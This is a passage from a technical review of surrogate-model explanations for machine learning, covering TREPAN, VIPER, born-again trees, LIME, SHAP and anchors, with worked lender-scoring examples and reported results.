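An R-squared of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than giving the target's average output every time. For four equally common types of applicant, the best surrogate that gives each feature a fixed number of points is 0.1 + 0.5A + 0.3B. It is off by 0.1 for every applicant, so its R-squared is 1 − 0.04/0.38, or about 0.89. It also reaches the same decision as the lender's model in all four cases. But the surrogate adds 0.5 for a steady income whatever the applicant's payment history, while the lender's model adds 0.3 for people with missed payments and 0.7 for people without. Readers can't tell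 from the fidelity of 0.89 that the surrogate leaves out this 0.4 difference, which depends on both features.

R-squared also depends on the choice of inputs, a problem engineers face when they fit surrogates to physical simulations. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of that work, warns that the resulting explanations describe the surrogate and are meaningful only where it is accurate.

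### Reading the weights or asking the network

Many early methods for extracting rules from neural networks used the networks' weights. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, describes the usual approach. The researcher treats each unit as a switch and works out from its weights which combinations of inputs turn it on. One unit might turn on when features 1 and 2 are both present, and another whenever feature 5 is present. The researcher then chains these rules together to link the inputs to the output.

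This approach is attractive because the rules come from the network's internal workings. But units in trained networks often take intermediate values, so treating them as on-off switches can be a poor approximation. A single unit may also mean little, because a network can spread one concept over many units. The set of rules tends to grow with the network, even if the larger network has learned nothing more complicated. Some methods also required the network to be trained in a special way, so they could not be used on a network already trained without it.

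Other methods tested candidate rules against the whole network without examining its individual units. The number of candidates makes this difficult. A rule can require a yes/no feature to be present, require it to be absent or leave it out, so *n* features allow 3ⁿ rules, or about 206 trillion for thirty features. Saito and Nakano, who published one of the first such methods in 1988, limited the length of the rules to keep the search manageable. As a result, their method could accept rules that the network did not follow.

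### How TREPAN builds a tree

The algorithm TREPAN uses neither the network's weights nor a search through rules. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik treat extraction as an ordinary learning problem, with the unusual advantage that the network can label any example the researcher invents. They therefore call the network an *oracle*.

TREPAN starts by running the network on its own training examples and replacing the true labels with the network's answers. An ordinary tree-learning program would then find the question that best separates the classes, split the examples on that question, and repeat this in each branch. But each split leaves fewer examples for choosing the next question. After four rounds of yes/no questions, 303 heart patients would be split into groups averaging 19, and a question that separates 19 patients well may do so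 by chance. TREPAN therefore adds invented examples, labelled by the network, until it has at least 1,000 to use in choosing each question.

An invented example has to fit all the answers that lead to its branch. Within those limits, TREPAN draws each feature's value at random, according to how often that value occurs in the training data. It draws the features separately, so it can produce impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man. The version in Craven's thesis reduces this problem by re-estimating the frequencies inside a branch if the examples there differ enough from the rest. Craven based the sampling on the training data because a small tree often can't match a network everywhere, and he preferred it to match on cases that are likely to occur. Sampling all possible inputs evenly would suit someone who wants similar fidelity everywhere.

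Most tree-learning programs finish one branch before they start another. TREPAN always expands the branch where it could gain the most fidelity, using this score for each branch *n*:

*f*(*n*) = reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*))

Reach is the share of examples that arrive at a branch, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A branch's score is its reach multiplied by one minus its fidelity, and TREPAN expands the branch with the highest score first. For example, a branch that receives 10% of the examples and agrees on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it before one that receives 40% and agrees on 90%, which scores 0.04. Because of this order, TREPAN can stop at any size and still have a reasonably good tree.

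TREPAN can combine several conditions in one question, called an *M-of-N* split, which tests whether at least M of the N conditions hold. For example, "at least two of: steady income, no missed payments" expresses the lender's whole policy in one question. TREPAN first finds the best single condition. It then tries adding others, with or without raising the number that must hold, and keeps the changes that separate the classes better.

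A branch stops growing when the network almost certainly gives the same answer for nearly all the examples that reach it. In the experiments, Craven and Shavlik required 95% confidence that at least 95% of the examples in a branch belonged to one class. By the formula in Craven's thesis, about 50 examples in a row with the same answer are enough. Craven and Shavlik also limited each tree to 15 questions, the number in a complete tree four questions deep.

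### What the trees recovered

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on heart disease (303 patients, 13 features), Congressional voting records (435 examples, 15 features) and two problems in genetics. One was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins (468 examples, 57 features). The other was to recognise the regions of DNA that code for proteins (20,000 examples, 64 features). They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the true labels. They measured accuracy and fidelity only on examples held back from training.

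| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in tree, C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on the promoters task was not statistically significant. So a tree fitted to the network's answers can predict the true labels better than one fitted to those labels directly, presumably because the network can label as many examples as TREPAN needs.

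The trees are less impressive as explanations of the networks. On promoters, the tree matched the network on 85.7% of examples, less often than it matched the true labels (87.6%), even though it was meant to describe the network. High fidelity also didn't guarantee that a tree kept the network's advantage over C4.5. TREPAN retained 80% of that advantage on heart disease but less than a third on protein coding, where its fidelity was almost as high.

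Counting only questions makes TREPAN's trees look simpler than they are, because one M-of-N question can contain many conditions. When conditions are counted instead, its promoter trees were about twice as long as C4.5's (23.8 against 11.2), while its protein-coding trees were still much shorter (36 against 155). Craven and Shavlik used these counts to estimate how easy the trees were to understand, but did not test the trees on readers.

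TREPAN needs only the network's answers, so it works equally well on other opaque models.

### Two runs, two trees

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) improved how such methods generate examples. Its algorithm first fits a mixture of bell curves to the training data, which captures some of the relationships between features. At each branch of the tree, it samples directly from the part of this mixture that meets the conditions leading to that branch. Breiman and Shang's earlier "born-again trees" method generated examples across the whole input space and discarded those that didn't reach the branch, so it ran short of examples deep in the tree.

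The new trees had higher fidelity than trees from CART, another standard tree-learning program, in all twelve of the additional comparisons that Bastani and colleagues ran. For a random forest that classified prostate cancer cases, for example, fidelity rose from 0.818 to 0.900. (These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms.)

Bastani and colleagues also tested whether repeated extractions from one model produce the same tree. They extracted ten trees from a random forest that predicted the risk of diabetes and counted how many corresponding questions used the same feature and the same threshold. On average, two trees had 52% of their questions in common with 2,000 samples per question, and 67% with 20,000. With Breiman and Shang's method, the figures were only 22% and 25%. Bastani and colleagues proved that their trees converge on a single tree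 as the number of samples increases, but even at 20,000 about a third of the questions still depended on which samples were drawn, and a reader who sees only one of the ten trees can't tell which questions those are.

### Extracting the policy of an agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called an *agent* learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its *policy* determines which action it takes in each situation. Surrogates are a common way to explain policies. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 88 works on interpretable policies, 34 of which use a surrogate, and finds that decision trees are the most common form.

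Fitting a surrogate to a policy is more complicated, because the surrogate's own moves affect which positions it meets when it plays the game. One early mistake can lead to positions that the original agent never reaches, so the training data has no examples of them. To fill this gap, an algorithm called DAGGER lets the surrogate play, records the action the agent would have taken in each position, adds these examples to the training data and fits the surrogate again.

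A surrogate's rate of agreement with the original model is also a poor guide to its performance. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, prove this with an example resembling a corridor. The best policy is to walk left and turn off just before the end to collect a large prize. A surrogate that always walks left agrees with this policy everywhere except at the turn but wins nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but wins a prize nearly as large at the other end.

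Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. It measures this loss as the difference between the agent's expected reward and its expected reward after the worst available action. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAGGER with plain agreement needed 7,967. The target network played from the screen image, but the tree used quantities such as the ball's position and speed, so it describes the network's play in terms of inputs the network never received.

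VIPER was designed to produce policies that people could prove safe, and one of these proofs showed that a surrogate can match the original model's performance in testing and still make mistakes that the original does not. On a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree and the network it was fitted to both played perfectly in testing. A program that checks all possible positions then found that the tree's paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The network did not make this mistake, though Bastani and colleagues could not rule out others. They fixed the tree by adding one question and proved that it would never lose.

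A proof about the tree doesn't carry over to the network. Someone who wants the guarantee has to use the tree instead of the network, which makes the tree an inherently interpretable model and no longer an explainer. If they keep the network and read the tree to understand it, they may find a fault that the network doesn't have, or miss one that it does.

The readable model can also be a program instead of a tree. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a short program that behaved similarly. Their programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and transferred more easily to new environments. But in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared several forms of policy and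 found that none gave the best balance of readability and performance on every task.

### How large the tree has to be

A larger tree can follow its target more closely, but people find it harder to take in. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the choice as a single quantity to minimise:

disagreement with the target + λ × complexity of the surrogate

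The researcher sets λ, the penalty for complexity. For the four equally common applicants, suppose each question in the tree adds 0.1. The exact tree has two questions and no disagreement, so its total is 0.2. It beats "decline everyone", which has no questions but disagrees on a quarter of applicants, for a total of 0.25. At 0.15 per question, the exact tree's total rises to 0.3 and "decline everyone" wins, even though this surrogate explains nothing.

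Some agents need much larger trees than others. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, turned ten trained agents into trees with at most 1,024 leaves (the end points that give an action), and then pruned them. Six leaves were enough to balance a pole on a cart. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, even the unpruned tree earned a reward of only 5,023, compared with the network's 8,898. VIPER had come within about 4% of a different, weaker HalfCheetah network, but its tree had 9,757 nodes.

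People can still trace one decision through such a tree, since each path includes only a small fraction of the questions, but they can't hold the whole policy in mind. For this reason, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls VIPER's deeper trees explainable but not interpretable. Some of their size may be avoidable, because *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees did not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

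Ringer and Tokic's most successful pruning method removes the parts of a tree that the agent rarely visits, and accepts each cut if the reward doesn't fall too far. This is a sensible way to get a small policy that works, but reward doesn't measure the tree's fidelity to the network. On one version of a spacecraft-landing task, the tree earned 233 before any pruning and the network only 149, so the tree is probably not a good description of how the network lands.

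### Matching the target on every input

Other methods allow no disagreement between the two models. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree with the same answer as a random forest on every possible input. This is feasible because a forest only compares features with fixed thresholds. The thresholds divide the space of inputs into boxes, and the forest's answer is constant inside each box. The algorithm finds the smallest tree for small groups of boxes, then combines the results into trees for larger groups.

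The number of boxes grows quickly. Nine features with nine thresholds each make a billion, and Vidal and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. They solved the problem for forests of ten small trees on six datasets. Neural networks don't divide the inputs as conveniently, and exact surrogates for them are generally infeasible.

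The exact single trees were much larger than the forests they reproduced. The forests had 51 leaves on average, counting all ten trees, while the single trees averaged 567 when the algorithm minimised depth and 227 when it minimised the number of leaves. For the breast cancer data, the smallest exact tree for a forest with 61 leaves had 890 leaves.

Vidal and colleagues then removed every question that had no training examples on one side. The average tree shrank from 567 leaves to 33, while its accuracy on new cases went from 80.4% to 80.3%. Most of the exact tree described how the forest would treat cases that never appeared in the data, some of them impossible. Such detail is useless to a doctor reading the tree, but an auditor who suspects that the forest behaves strangely on rare cases might want the part that was cut. Vidal and Ferry's survey describes a compromise that requires an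 exact match only on plausible inputs, though the researcher must then decide which inputs are plausible.

Even when a forest and its born-again tree agree on every input, they reach their outputs differently, because the forest takes a vote among many trees and the born-again tree is a single tree. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes *external* fidelity, which is agreement on outputs, from *internal* fidelity, which concerns how the two models reach their decisions.

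### High fidelity to the wrong part

A surrogate may agree closely with a network and still miss what the network does better than a simpler model. Eshbaugh (2025) tested this in *Faithful to What?* with three models for each dataset: a neural network, a linear model fitted to the true values, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs. For medical insurance costs, the surrogate had an R-squared of 0.92 with the network, which many researchers would consider high.

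| Model of insurance costs | R-squared with the true costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The network was better than the ordinary linear model because it had learned something nonlinear, which a linear surrogate can't express. The insurance surrogate therefore can't show why the network predicted costs so well. The lender's model loses its 0.4 interaction in the same way when a researcher fits fixed points to it.

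It is more surprising that the surrogate did worse than the ordinary linear model, and flaws in the network may be partly responsible. If both linear models are least-squares fits to the same data, the surrogate can do worse only to the extent that the network's errors follow a linear pattern, which better training should have removed. Eshbaugh writes in the abstract that surrogates fell below the linear model in "several cases", but the results show this only for the insurance data. A surrogate is also meant to describe the network, including its errors, so a low score against the true costs doesn't make it a bad description. The result matters most to scientists who hope to learn about the world from the surrogate, and to developers who want to know what they gain from the extra complexity.

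Eshbaugh's last experiment used California house prices. The network and surrogate learned only from homes in the middle 80% by income, where fidelity was about 0.65 and the surrogate predicted prices worse than the network. Among the top tenth, fidelity was about the same, but the surrogate predicted prices better than the network. Among the bottom tenth, fidelity fell to 0.289. The surrogate would give a homeowner there a poor explanation of how the network had valued the house, and the homeowner could not tell this from the 0.65 figure.

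## Fitting a simple model around one decision

The homeowner in the last example needs an explanation of one valuation, so the surrogate doesn't have to be right about the rest of California. A *local surrogate* is a simple model that a researcher fits around a single input. It has to agree with the target only on similar inputs.

This is often possible even when the target is very complicated, because a curve looks almost straight over a short enough stretch. Suppose a network's price estimates rise steeply with income in poor districts and level off in rich ones. No straight line fits the whole curve, but a steep line works well for a poor district and a nearly flat one for a rich district. The same is true of the lender's model. The best formula with fixed points for each feature missed each of the four applicants' scores by 0.1. A formula of the same kind matches every score exactly if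 it only has to cover the approved applicant and the two who differ from her in one feature.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) turned this idea into LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and DARPA gave LIME as its example of model induction. LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any target model.

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person would recognise, which may differ from the features the target uses. In a text these parts are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. LIME then makes thousands of copies of the input, each with randomly chosen words deleted or patches greyed out. It runs the target on every copy and records the output. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts those outputs from which parts remain, counting the copies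 that closely resemble the original most heavily. The linear model's weights are the explanation. A large positive weight on a word means that the word pushed the target towards its decision.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model with the lowest total of two quantities:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The input whose decision needs explaining |
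| f | The target model |
| G | The family of simple models allowed, usually linear ones |
| g | One model from that family |
| πₓ | The weighting that favours copies close to x |
| L(f, g, πₓ) | The weighted disagreement between g and f |
| Ω(g) | A penalty for the complexity of g |
| ξ(x) | The explanation, which is the g with the lowest total |

The disagreement is a weighted sum of squared differences over all the altered copies:

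L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy in the form that the target accepts, and z′ is the same copy written as a list of ones and zeros for parts that are on or off. The weight of each copy is

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D measures the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of only 0.02.

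For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for explanations with up to K parts and to infinity for longer ones. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses them with Lasso, a form of regression that drops weak features, and then fits their weights by least squares. Using 5,000 copies, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one decision made by a forest of 1,000 trees. It took about ten minutes to explain how Inception, Google's image-recognition network, classified one photograph.

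The method requires the model being explained to output a number, but it can be adapted to models that write text. In *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, Dehghani (2025) changes the words of a prompt, measures how far the language model's responses shift, and fits a weighted linear model to those distances. The linear model's coefficients estimate how much each word of the prompt affected the response.

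Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a target model uses by running it on small decision trees and linear models that used at most ten words for any one review. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. They also noted that LIME, which greys out patches of an image, can't show that a model labels photographs "retro" for their sepia tone, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

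### Finding a planted fault

The researchers used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-back messages. For one message, LIME's explanation highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a new collection of web pages, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many such clues, scored lower on the newsgroup messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). The explanation had therefore revealed a fault that did not show up in the usual accuracy test.

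In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labeled the image "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the other two misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators judged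 whether each answer mentioned the snow or background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment is good evidence that local explanations can expose a simple, visible shortcut to people who know what a shortcut is. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. The experiment also didn't include a reliable classifier, so explanations that made the students suspicious of every model would have lowered trust just as well.

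A model may make thousands of decisions, too many for a person to read an explanation of each. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure that picks a small set of explanations covering as many of the important features as possible, so that a person with limited time doesn't read the same explanation repeatedly.

### Averaging over every order

LIME's weights depend on choices that its inventors made by judgement, including the distance measure and the width. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted to derive the weights from principles instead. They used the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among the players who cooperated to earn it (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). In an explanation, the features are the players, and the payoff is the change in the target's output.

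The approved applicant scores 1.0, while someone with neither a steady income nor a clean record scores 0.2. An explanation must divide the difference of 0.8 among the features. One way is to add the features one at a time and credit each with the rise it causes, but the credit then depends on the order in which they are added.

| Order | Scores along the way | Credit to steady income (A) | Credit to clean record (B) |
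|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.2 → 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B, then A | 0.2 → 0.3 → 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The Shapley value of a feature is its average credit over all possible orders of adding the features. Steady income gets 0.5 and the clean record gets 0.3, which add up to 0.8. Each value includes half of the 0.4 that the model adds only when both features are present.

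With more features, many orders give a feature the same credit, because only the set of features added before it matters. The formula groups those orders together:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, n is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features that excludes i. f(S) is the target's output when only the features in S are present. The features in S can come before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining features can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. The first bracket is therefore the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

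Shapley derived the value from conditions that a fair division should meet. As *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics states them, the shares add up to the whole payoff, relabelling the players doesn't affect what they get, and a player's share in two games combined is the sum of the shares in each. Lundberg and Lee adapted a related result to explanations that add up one number per feature. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The numbers must add up to the target's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall when the target changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They called their version SHAP, for Shapley Additive Explanations.

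These conditions make the division fair but not necessarily useful. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide up a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1. For fever, this is the average of +5, its effect when added first, and −3, its effect when added to a cough. People's most common answer matched SHAP much better than it matched LIME. But a doctor who reads "fever: +1" could easily conclude that curing the fever would lower the score by 1, when it would raise the score from 2 to 5.

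### Shapley values from a weighted fit

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard. Researchers can sample some of the orders instead, or train a network to predict the values. Lundberg and Lee found another way, called KernelSHAP, which keeps LIME's procedure of switching features on and off and fitting a linear model. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had already described LIME's explanations as approximate Shapley values with a different weighting. KernelSHAP uses the weighting that makes the match exact when the fit includes every combination:

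π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

M is the number of features, k is the number turned on in the copy z′, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. KernelSHAP has no complexity penalty.

With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a copy with nine features on or only one on, and about 0.0014 to a copy with five on. LIME would give the one-feature copy almost no weight because it is so unlike the original. KernelSHAP gives it as much weight as a near-copy because Shapley values take into account every stage between the starting point and the input. KernelSHAP is local because it explains one decision, but it also uses inputs unlike the original.

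When all the features are on, or none are, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. In practice, this forces the linear model to match the target exactly at both ends. For the approved applicant, the surrogate must therefore give 0.2 with both features off and 1.0 with both on, so the two features' weights must add up to 0.8. The other two applicants count equally, and the closest fit to their scores is

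*g*(A, B) = 0.2 + 0.5A + 0.3B

The weights are the Shapley values, as intended. But this surrogate gives 0.7 to the applicant with a steady income and missed payments, whose actual score is 0.5, so it would approve someone the lender declines. If the approved applicant missed payments, her score would fall by 0.5, which a Shapley value of 0.3 doesn't show.

### What the baseline does

An ordinary model can't run with a feature missing, so an explainer has to fill in a value for each absent feature. The starting point, with every feature absent, is called the *baseline*. The calculation above used an applicant with neither feature as its baseline. SHAP usually uses the target's average output over a set of data, and KernelSHAP fills in the absent features with values from that data.

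The choice of baseline can change which feature looks most important. Here are the approved applicant's Shapley values for four baselines, including the group of 100 applicants from the previous section, most of whom have a steady income.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Steady income | Clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with neither | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Someone with a steady income and missed payments | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
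| Average of the four kinds, equally common | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average of the 100 applicants | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

In the last row, her income gets little credit because 80 of the 100 applicants also have an income. All four rows are correct answers to different questions. The baseline serves as Miller's foil, the alternative that the person asking for an explanation has in mind. If a report gives SHAP values without the baseline, readers have to guess which question was asked.

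### Rules instead of weights

A list of weights doesn't show which other cases it applies to. In a pair of examples from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), the word "not" pushes a model towards a positive verdict on "This movie is not bad", and a reader might wrongly expect it to do the same in a sentence containing "not good". The paper's alternative to LIME gives a rule, called an *anchor*, such as "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the model will predict positive".

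An anchor must hold for the input being explained and have high *precision*. Precision is the share of altered inputs that get the same decision, counting only those that satisfy the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues required 95%. Among qualifying rules, they prefer the one with the greatest *coverage*, the share of all altered inputs to which it applies. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It keeps several promising candidates and queries the target until the most precise ones can be identified with confidence. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds this up by storing rules and reusing them.

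If the altered inputs have the same distribution as the group of 100 applicants, the anchor for an applicant with neither a steady income nor a clean record is "missed payments, so declined". This rule has 100% precision, meaning it correctly predicts the lender's decision for all 60 applicants it covers. "No steady income, so declined" is equally precise but covers only 20. However, the first rule could leave the applicant thinking that a clean record alone would get her approved.

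Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME by asking 26 students to predict what a model would do with new cases. Students could also answer "I don't know". On census data, after one LIME explanation, students made predictions for 89% of the cases and got 68% of those right. After one anchor, they made predictions for only 43% but got all of those right. Anchors work less well near a decision boundary. For one person with a predicted 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, the anchor needed nine of twelve possible conditions, so it applied to hardly anyone else.

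### How wide the neighbourhood should be

Anchors adjust their own reach, but LIME needs someone to set σ. The approved applicant shows how much depends on it. A linear model fitted only to her and the two applicants who differ from her in one feature is

*g*(A, B) = −0.2 + 0.7A + 0.5B

The slope of 0.7 is what she would lose without a steady income, and 0.5 is what she would lose without a clean record. The slopes add up to 1.2, more than the 0.8 difference between her and someone with neither, because each includes the 0.4 that depends on both features. If the fit also includes the applicant with neither, the slopes shrink as σ grows, because a larger σ gives that applicant more weight. In this table, the distance is 1 for one changed feature and √2 for two.

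| Width σ | Slope for steady income | Slope for clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Extremely wide | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The lender's model is the same in every row. (The last row equals the Shapley values only because there are two features. With more, the two methods generally differ even then.)

A narrow neighbourhood usually makes a linear fit more accurate, but it can be too narrow to be informative. A random forest's output changes only when an input crosses a threshold, so it may be constant within a small enough neighbourhood, and every slope in the linear fit would then be zero. A neighbourhood can also be too wide. LIME's default width is ¾√n for n features, which Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) argue in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* is too large to be truly local.

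Even within a fixed neighbourhood, a surrogate may fit worst near the point it is supposed to explain. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) fitted surrogates around 50 points where a small neural network was almost evenly split between two classes. The average squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 close to the point. Only 4.3% of the random samples fell in that inner region, so they had little influence on the fit or the overall score. These were hard cases, because a network's output can change quickly near a boundary, but people are also most likely to question borderline decisions.

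### Samples that could not exist

Local surrogates learn from altered inputs, some of which make no sense. Burger altered the records of people in US census data by adding random noise to five numerical features. About 73% of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because they had a negative capital gain or loss. If a person's capital gain and capital loss are both zero, noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four. Noise that preserved the correlations between features produced no fewer impossible records.

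Correlated features cause a subtler problem. In a standard breast cancer dataset, the radius and perimeter of a tumour cell's nucleus are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger varied them independently, 66.4% of the samples were unusual compared with the real data, but only 11.7% were when the noise kept the correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly related, the figures were 7.5% and 7.3%. The target model's training data had no nuclei with a large radius and a small perimeter, so its predictions for them may be unrelated to its predictions for real patients.

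SHAP has no fully satisfactory way to fill in missing features when they depend on each other. Suppose the lender also records whether applicants have a payslip, which everyone with a steady income has and nobody else does. The scoring model ignores payslips. An explainer that fills in the missing features independently correctly gives the payslip zero, but it has to run the model on impossible applicants who have a payslip and no steady income. Lundberg and Lee instead defined SHAP values using the output expected given the features already known. That definition considers only possible applicants, but it gives the payslip credit for revealing a steady income. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, steady income and the payslip would each get 0.14 for the approved applicant. This would mislead an engineer who wants to know what the model uses, but someone looking for indirect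 discrimination might want to know that a feature the model ignores still predicts its scores. KernelSHAP normally assumes independence because that makes the calculation easier.

Random sampling adds to the uncertainty. In another experiment, Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people from the census data. He built each neighbourhood from the 150 most similar real records, which avoided impossible people. When he drew a second sample from the same records, the most important feature changed in 8% of cases. Shuffling each feature separately, which breaks the correlations between features, changed it in 20%. Yet the surrogates' squared disagreement with the forest on other real people stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. If a lender chose its principal reasons for refusal from such explanations, some applicants' reasons would depend on the random draw.

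With LIME's own sampling procedure, the top feature differed from the one found with real records in 90% of cases, and the disagreement on real people rose to 0.017. A detector flagged 36% of LIME's samples as unusual, compared with 10% of real records held back for comparison. LIME's procedure differs from Burger's in several ways, including how widely its samples spread, so the experiment can't show which difference matters most.

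### Surrogates that bend

Many researchers have tried to improve LIME by replacing its straight-line surrogate. Shrestha and colleagues' method, HF-LIME, uses a surrogate made of connected straight pieces, whose slope can change at chosen points. The surrogate can also include terms that depend on several features together, so it could reproduce the lender's formula exactly, including the 0.4. LIME draws samples widely and then gives the distant ones less weight, while HF-LIME draws most of its samples nearby. An earlier method, LEMON, also samples nearby but keeps the linear surrogate, so comparing all three methods separates the effects of the two changes.

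They measured the typical error in predicted probability for three kinds of target on five datasets. The results for a neural network on credit data reflect the general pattern.

| Width σ | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.258 | 0.152 | 0.140 |
| 1.0 | 0.269 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
| ¾√n (about 2.9) | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| 4.0 | 0.876 | 0.348 | 0.330 |

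Across all the tests, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average and 32% lower than LEMON's. Better sampling alone accounts for much of the improvement over LIME, since LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's. LEMON did better than HF-LIME in at least one test, with an error of 0.228 against 0.287 for a neural network on breast cancer data at the default width.

The comparison also favours methods that sample nearby, because the test inputs came from the same kind of neighbourhood. Those inputs lie in every direction from the original, and some couldn't describe a real person, so a low error doesn't establish that the surrogate is accurate for real people. A reader who wants one number per feature still has to decide how to handle a term that involves two features.

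*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) fits an ordinary decision tree to the neighbourhood and converts it into a small neural network with the same structure. An ordinary tree sends an input either left or right at each threshold, but the converted tree shifts gradually from one branch to the other. Further training adjusts all the thresholds together to match the target more closely. The paper tests the method on eight datasets with a four-layer neural network as the target. It measures fidelity by R-squared, and stability by how similar the feature weights remain when the sampling is repeated, where 1 means the weights keep identical proportions.

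| Dataset | Fidelity: linear | Fidelity: ordinary tree | Fidelity: neural tree | Stability: linear | Stability: neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
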